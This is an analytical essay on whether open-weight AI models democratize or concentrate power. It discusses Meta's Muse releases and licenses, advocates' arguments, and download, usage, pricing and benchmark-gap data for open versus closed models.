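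In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg says the company will resume releasing "some" open models now that its new labs are running. His central argument is that a balance of power makes AI safe. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would work better than they do today. He applies the same reasoning to businesses and computer security. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, and he calls open source an important force against centralization.

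The essay is less persuasive as an answer to the two papers, because access to a capable assistant does not give people control over the resources behind it. Most of the proposed benefits depend on personal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for their users, which Meta would build and run. It would offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra compute to those who wanted more. Zuckerberg writes that Meta, other leading labs and cloud companies must build enough compute to keep most AI working toward people's own goals, so a few companies would still own the data centers. He promises a private mode in which Meta could not see users' information, and he gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, but neither commitment gives users a say in how Meta trains its models.

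Zuckerberg also uses openness to argue for policies that would help Meta. To keep American open source models ahead, he wants the government to loosen restrictions on training data and protect distillation, which Llama 2's license had forbidden. But he opposes restricting foreign open models, which is harder to explain as an attempt to protect Meta from competitors.

Meta released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August and promised to open the much larger Muse Spark 1.2. Meta says it built Glimmer for agents that run on a user's own device. Glimmer's base model has the permissive Apache 2.0 license, according to NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*. Meta opened Spark 1.2 on October 15, 2026, under different terms.

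| Date | Model | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers, until the leak |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Download under Meta's own license |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Download under Meta's own license |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | None |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Download under Apache 2.0 |
| October 12, 2026 | Muse Wonder | None |
| October 15, 2026 | Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | Download under the Muse Model License |

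Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls the model "open-weight" rather than "open source", a label that the Open Source Initiative had disputed since Llama 2. The Muse Model License is free for developers who adapt the model or build it into their own software. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million in 12 months (Riley, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, 2026). Products must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and the license bars military and critical infrastructure uses.

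Cloud companies could build a business on MongoDB's software without negotiating with MongoDB. The hosting clause prevents large hosts from doing the same with Meta's weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, the clause also appears to disqualify Meta's models from the EU's exemption.

PyTorch helped with Meta's release by publishing *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) the same day, introducing the model and PyTorch tools for running it faster and training it further. But the open model does not tie its users to PyTorch or to Meta's hardware, since developers can use competing tools, including Apple's MLX framework, and Meta optimized the model for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia.

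### Did openness make Meta more powerful?

The sequence of releases fits the account in *Open (For Business)* well. Meta gave its models away while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI and had no business selling access to them. It closed Muse Spark once it had a stronger product, and by the time it opened version 1.2, it had better models that it could keep closed. It had already launched version 1.3 in September and would not say at the time whether it would open the weights, according to Constantin. Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that Meta intends to keep proprietary, came out three days before the open release, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

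Meta's business changed over the same period. According to Faridi's *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (2026), it launched Muse Wonder partly to earn subscription income beyond advertising. Zuckerberg expects the Muse agent to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps, according to Bell's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026). Meta now also lists a Model API, which lets developers use its models, among its products. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that open models cost Meta little because it did not sell access. That argument is now weaker, and Meta opens less of its best work.

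Safety may explain part of the change. Zuckerberg had warned in 2025 that more capable models would need more caution, and Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can run it outside Meta's own services. Meta had both commercial and safety reasons to keep its newest model closed, so it is unclear from the timing alone which mattered more.

Openness did not put Meta ahead. After more than two years of downloads and outside improvements to Llama, it still needed what Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, calls a "complete talent reboot", and it had to commit more than $100 billion to infrastructure and equipment before it knew whether the new models would work. Chinese developers came to dominate open-weight AI, according to *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle. On one coding test, Riley reports, Muse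 Spark Open scored 76.4 against 85 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Meta's recovery depended on money, chips and expensive hires. This supports the claim that openness is insufficient, because even a giant company could not take the lead through it, but it counts against the idea that free labor gave Meta a decisive advantage.

One could answer that Meta never needed the best model. Like IBM, it may have wanted only to protect its position, in this case in social media and advertising, by stopping a competitor from controlling something its products depended on. Zuckerberg's complaints about Apple support that reading of his motives. But showing entrenchment would require evidence that Meta's hold on those markets is stronger than it would have been with a closed Llama, and none has emerged. Developers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI also gained, and Meta did not profit at their expense.

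Stronger evidence might resemble Google's conduct with Android, where it used the Play Store to influence which other products manufacturers could sell. The hosting clause gives Meta something to bargain with, but its reported terms do not require hosts to promote the Muse agent or turn away competing models. Baseten, Fireworks, Nebius and Together AI all offered Muse Spark Open on its first day, and all four also serve Kimi K3, a competing model.

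## What open-source advocates answer, and who makes and uses open models

Meta did not respond to the two papers, but several open source advocates did, and most of them accept that openness alone is not enough to democratize AI. They want it combined with public money and public institutions. Other advocates, writing in the months before the preprint appeared, made stronger claims for open models, above all that they let small firms compete with large ones. Researchers have since collected a good deal of evidence on who makes, uses and earns money from open models.

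### Openness with public infrastructure

Open Future, a European think tank, has argued since 2020 that openness can both challenge and enable concentrations of power, which it calls the paradox of open. A month after the preprint, Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023) agreed that openness alone will not democratize AI. It quoted a review by Luis Villa, an open-source lawyer, who wrote that openness is "not a magic bullet to the heart of power". But Open Future insists that any alternative to Big Tech's AI must be open.

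Open Future wants the EU to pay for computing power that open source researchers can use. It points to a petition from LAION, a German association known for its open datasets, for a publicly funded and democratically governed facility that could build large models. For data, Open Future proposes a commons in which contributors keep some control and anyone who trains on the data gives something back. That would suit a group like Te Hiku Media, which expects that if it simply publishes its data, outsiders will profit most.

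Open Future later invited Widder, West and Whittaker to discuss the preprint on one of its monthly calls. According to Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024), the participants agreed that openness no longer works as a universal remedy. They gave cryptocurrency as a recent example of a supposedly democratizing technology with its own concentration of power.

AI Now, where West works, published a similar argument in 2024. Tiwari, in *The Openness Imperative*, cites the preprint for the point that a few companies keep their models, data and tools closed, which he treats as a reason for more openness. He cites it again in warning that openness is not a complete solution. He wants governments to fund shared computing, make open licensing and public governance conditions of the funding, and enforce antitrust law. The *Nature* paper also calls for antitrust enforcement. They differ mostly in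 emphasis, with Tiwari starting from what openness can do against concentrated power and Widder and colleagues from how companies can use openness.

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, focus more on what happens after a developer finishes a model. They call published weights "inert" until someone pays to run them, adapts them and builds a usable product. They compare open AI to a free library so large that readers cannot find a book without hiring a private guide. Research funders sometimes pay for training but rarely for inference, so Tan and colleagues want governments, universities and nonprofits to host open models as well as build them.

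One objection is that companies already offer good models cheaply or for free. Tan and colleagues reply that "access is not governance", since a company can withdraw a service or change a license at any time. They give more weight to the worry that public projects will be slow and that private interests will capture them, and they answer it with successes such as GPS and the internet. GPS is an imperfect precedent, because an additional GPS user costs the government nothing, whereas every question to a model takes compute. Tan and colleagues also concede that Meta and similar companies would benefit from publicly funded inference, because cheaper inference makes the applications built on it more valuable. A public service could therefore help the largest firms, depending on the conditions attached to it.

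### Small firms and the "barnacles"

Advocates defended open models on several grounds in the first half of 2023. LAION argued in an open letter to the European Parliament that open models help small European companies compete. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo wrote that open models were spreading control over AI beyond large corporations. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, opposed plans to license AI developers. They feared that licensing would leave only a few developers and produce a monoculture, in which many products run on the same model and share its flaws.

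Widder and colleagues answer such hopes by describing fine-tuned products as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The image implies that a small firm depends on whoever trained its base model, and that the trainer is a large technology company. Both were often true in 2023, when many developers were starting from Meta's Llama.

A firm that fine-tunes Kimi K3 depends on Moonshot in the same way, but Moonshot is not a technology giant. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes it as going toe to toe with Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources". Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests a practical reason for giving the weights away, since K3 could then spread far beyond Moonshot's own computing infrastructure. Here openness helps a challenger against richer rivals, which is nearly the opposite of entrenchment. Alibaba, which makes the popular Qwen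 models, fits the entrenchment argument better because it is a cloud giant. A startup that moves from Llama to Qwen still depends on a giant, though a Chinese one instead of an American one.

Unlike barnacles, firms can also move. Because fine-tuning is cheap, a firm that is unhappy with one base model can fine-tune another, provided that several good ones exist. This gives some independence even to a firm that could never train its own model. But if nearly everyone builds on one or two open models, Kapoor and Narayanan's monoculture can develop among open models too.

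### Who makes the models that people download

The most thorough evidence on who makes and uses open models comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analyzed its download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, which gave the team more precise records than the public counts. The team counted at most one download per user per day, because automatic programs fetch the same files repeatedly. For the main comparisons, they excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because old software often loads such models without anyone using them.

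Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of model downloads on Hugging Face, but by 2025 their share had become marginal. The change began with Stable Diffusion, an image generator developed outside those companies, which thousands of people adapted to their own styles and purposes. Even when Longpre and colleagues credited adapted models to the developer of the base model rather than to the person who adapted them, developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from 20 percent to more than 50 percent. Most adapted models on Hugging Face are not built on Big Tech's models.

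Downloads may not stay spread across many developers. Longpre and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all market shares. The index is 1 if a single developer has every download and 0.1 (10 × 0.1²) if ten developers have equal shares. It fell steeply until 2024 and started to rise in 2025, as two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, together reached 14 percent of recent downloads. Chinese models had 17.1 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, ahead of American models at 15.8 percent. Longpre and colleagues suspect a cycle in which a new technology first disperses power and its leaders then concentrate it again.

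Openness in the fuller sense declined over the same years. Models with available training data fell from 79 percent of downloads in 2022 to about 39 percent in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Maximally open models, on which Widder and colleagues rest their argument, have relatively few users. Tan and colleagues report that in late May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had 6 million monthly downloads, EleutherAI's Pythia had 900,000, and a version of the Allen Institute's OLMo had 29,000.

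Downloads are better evidence of access than of power. Download counts treat a hobbyist who tries a model once the same as a company that serves it to millions of people, and they leave out closed models. Most of the downloaded models are also small, and the median download in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth as many as Kimi K3. Google, Meta and OpenAI have lost influence over which models people download from Hugging Face, but OpenAI found users for ChatGPT without relying on that site.

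### Usage, prices and revenue

Programmers use the website OpenRouter to send requests to hundreds of open and closed models through one interface. The site publishes how many tokens each model handles and at what price, so open and closed models can be compared directly. Nagle and Yue (2025) collected this data daily from May to September 2025 for *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. The site handled just under 1 percent of the inference market.

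Open models processed 21 percent of the tokens on average but brought in 4 percent of the revenue, because they cost about one-sixth as much as closed ones. They scored about 90 percent as high as closed models on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science. Competition among hosts explains much of the price difference. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Nagle, who also works for the Linux Foundation, told MIT Sloan that such hosts resemble Red Hat, which sells software and support built around Linux.

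Nagle and Yue then looked for cases in which customers used a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. If all of these customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70 percent. Across the whole market, the estimated savings for 2025 would be $24.8 billion. The estimate leaves out anything that price and benchmarks miss, including reliability, trust and the difficulty of switching. These factors may keep customers with the large suppliers. If so, publishing an equally good model will not be enough to move them, which supports the insufficiency claim without relying on the cost of compute.

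Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Three of the four work for Microsoft or Amazon. They found an even larger price difference on OpenRouter, about 90 percent at equal capability, yet open models stayed below 30 percent of tokens. The number of companies hosting models grew from 27 to 90 during 2025. The market leader changed often, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point in the year. The competition for first place was real, but it was among well-funded companies that mainly sell closed models.

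In June 2026, the investor Tunguz found that open-weight models handled 69 percent of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify. In August, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese developers had made seven of them. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests that month, after Google had led for 51 weeks. The claim that customers will not use open models at scale is therefore out of date, at least for programmers who can switch easily. However, OpenRouter attracts such programmers, and its data exclude consumer subscriptions and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

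Revenue changes more slowly than usage. If open models still cost one-sixth as much as closed ones, 69 percent of tokens would bring in only about 27 percent of revenue. Much of that money would go to the hosts that run the chips, and developers would be paid only for requests they served themselves. Low prices benefit customers but leave developers less to spend on the next model.

Open weights do limit what a developer can charge. When DeepSeek raised its output prices between 2.3- and 4.6-fold in August 2026, its customers could look for another company running the same weights, while customers of a closed model would have had to pay or change models. This price competition also threatens the leading closed developers. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations that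 depend on frontier AI staying scarce. The same report described Nvidia's growing family of open models as a bet that customizable AI will raise demand for its chips. Nvidia would then be doing what IBM did with Linux, and openness could weaken OpenAI and Anthropic while strengthening Nvidia.

Surveys give a better picture of ordinary firms. Mozilla, which has long promoted open source, ran one in May 2026 with the research company SlashData. Among developers adding AI to their applications, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. But only 51 percent of developers using open models had put them into a working product, compared with 63 percent of those using closed models.

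The difference comes almost entirely from larger organizations. At small businesses, 53 percent of open-model users and 54 percent of closed-model users had reached production. At large enterprises, the figures were 57 and 73 percent. The small-business figures partly support LAION's case, because small firms that choose open models deploy them about as often as those that choose closed ones. Developers named high infrastructure or compute costs as an obstacle more often than any other, as Widder and colleagues would expect, but only 27 percent did so. Seventeen percent said the models were not good enough.

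### How far open models trail

When the preprint appeared in 2023, the best open models were clearly worse than closed ones. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* gives Llama 2 an average score of 39.9 on four benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7. The gap has since become short enough to count in days. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured it for each major open-weight model by counting back from the release of its weights to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale.

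| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo (December 2026) | Amazon | 175 |

The delay grows each day until a better open model comes out. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The delay also varies by task. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

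A three-month delay hardly matters to a firm using a model to sort invoices, but it matters more in cybersecurity, where whoever finds a flaw first can repair or exploit it before others know of it. Raschka compares only public models and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Closed developers can therefore decide who uses their strongest systems first. We also can't tell from the delay who will pay for the next open model. Meta stopped releasing weights for a time once it had a stronger product. Amazon sells computing power, so it may gain when customers need chips to run Ergo, but Ergo is too new to have had a measurable effect.

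### Whittaker's position in 2026

In August 2023 Whittaker told Knight (2023) that openness does not democratize AI and that companies had used it "to entrench and expand centralized power". Before the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, Whittaker (2026) said in *Open Source*, an interview published by AI Now, that "openness should be the floor" for trustworthy technology. Signal publishes its code so that outside researchers can check whether it does what Signal promises.

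She says a factory can run an open model on its own machines to keep its data confidential, and researchers can examine and extend a published dataset. Signal uses a small open model to find faces in photographs so that users can blur them without the pictures leaving the phone. She says large language models are too big to run on a phone. Smaller language models do fit, and versions of Llama and Qwen with a billion parameters or fewer were among the most downloaded recent models in Longpre and colleagues' data, though they are far less capable than the models behind popular chatbots.

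Her view of the insufficiency claim has not changed. Besides the points about data, labor and infrastructure, she argues that open AI does not challenge the large companies' distribution networks or their ability to set standards. She calls the promise of democratization "narrative arbitrage" because it borrows the reputation that open source earned with ordinary software. The entrenchment claim is much less prominent. She says that misplaced faith in openness distracts people from better solutions, but she does not repeat that companies use open releases to expand their power. The interview is short and edited, so this omission does not mean she has retracted the claim, but in it she argues mainly from what openness cannot do.

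The preprint focused on a handful of large companies, but Whittaker now also describes two centers of power, the United States and China. She thinks other countries are right to worry about their independence and that this worry makes openness appealing to them. AI Now's introduction to the interview calls open source AI a "false promise" in these circumstances. Governments are acting on their worry about independence. The EU, Canada and India are investing in open AI, and Mozilla reports that 47 countries restrict foreign processing for critical work.

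"False promise" is too strong if a country only wants to keep using a model it already has. A government with enough chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers, keep its citizens' data in the country, and keep using the model even if Moonshot never publishes another. To train a successor, the government would still need its own compute, data and engineers.
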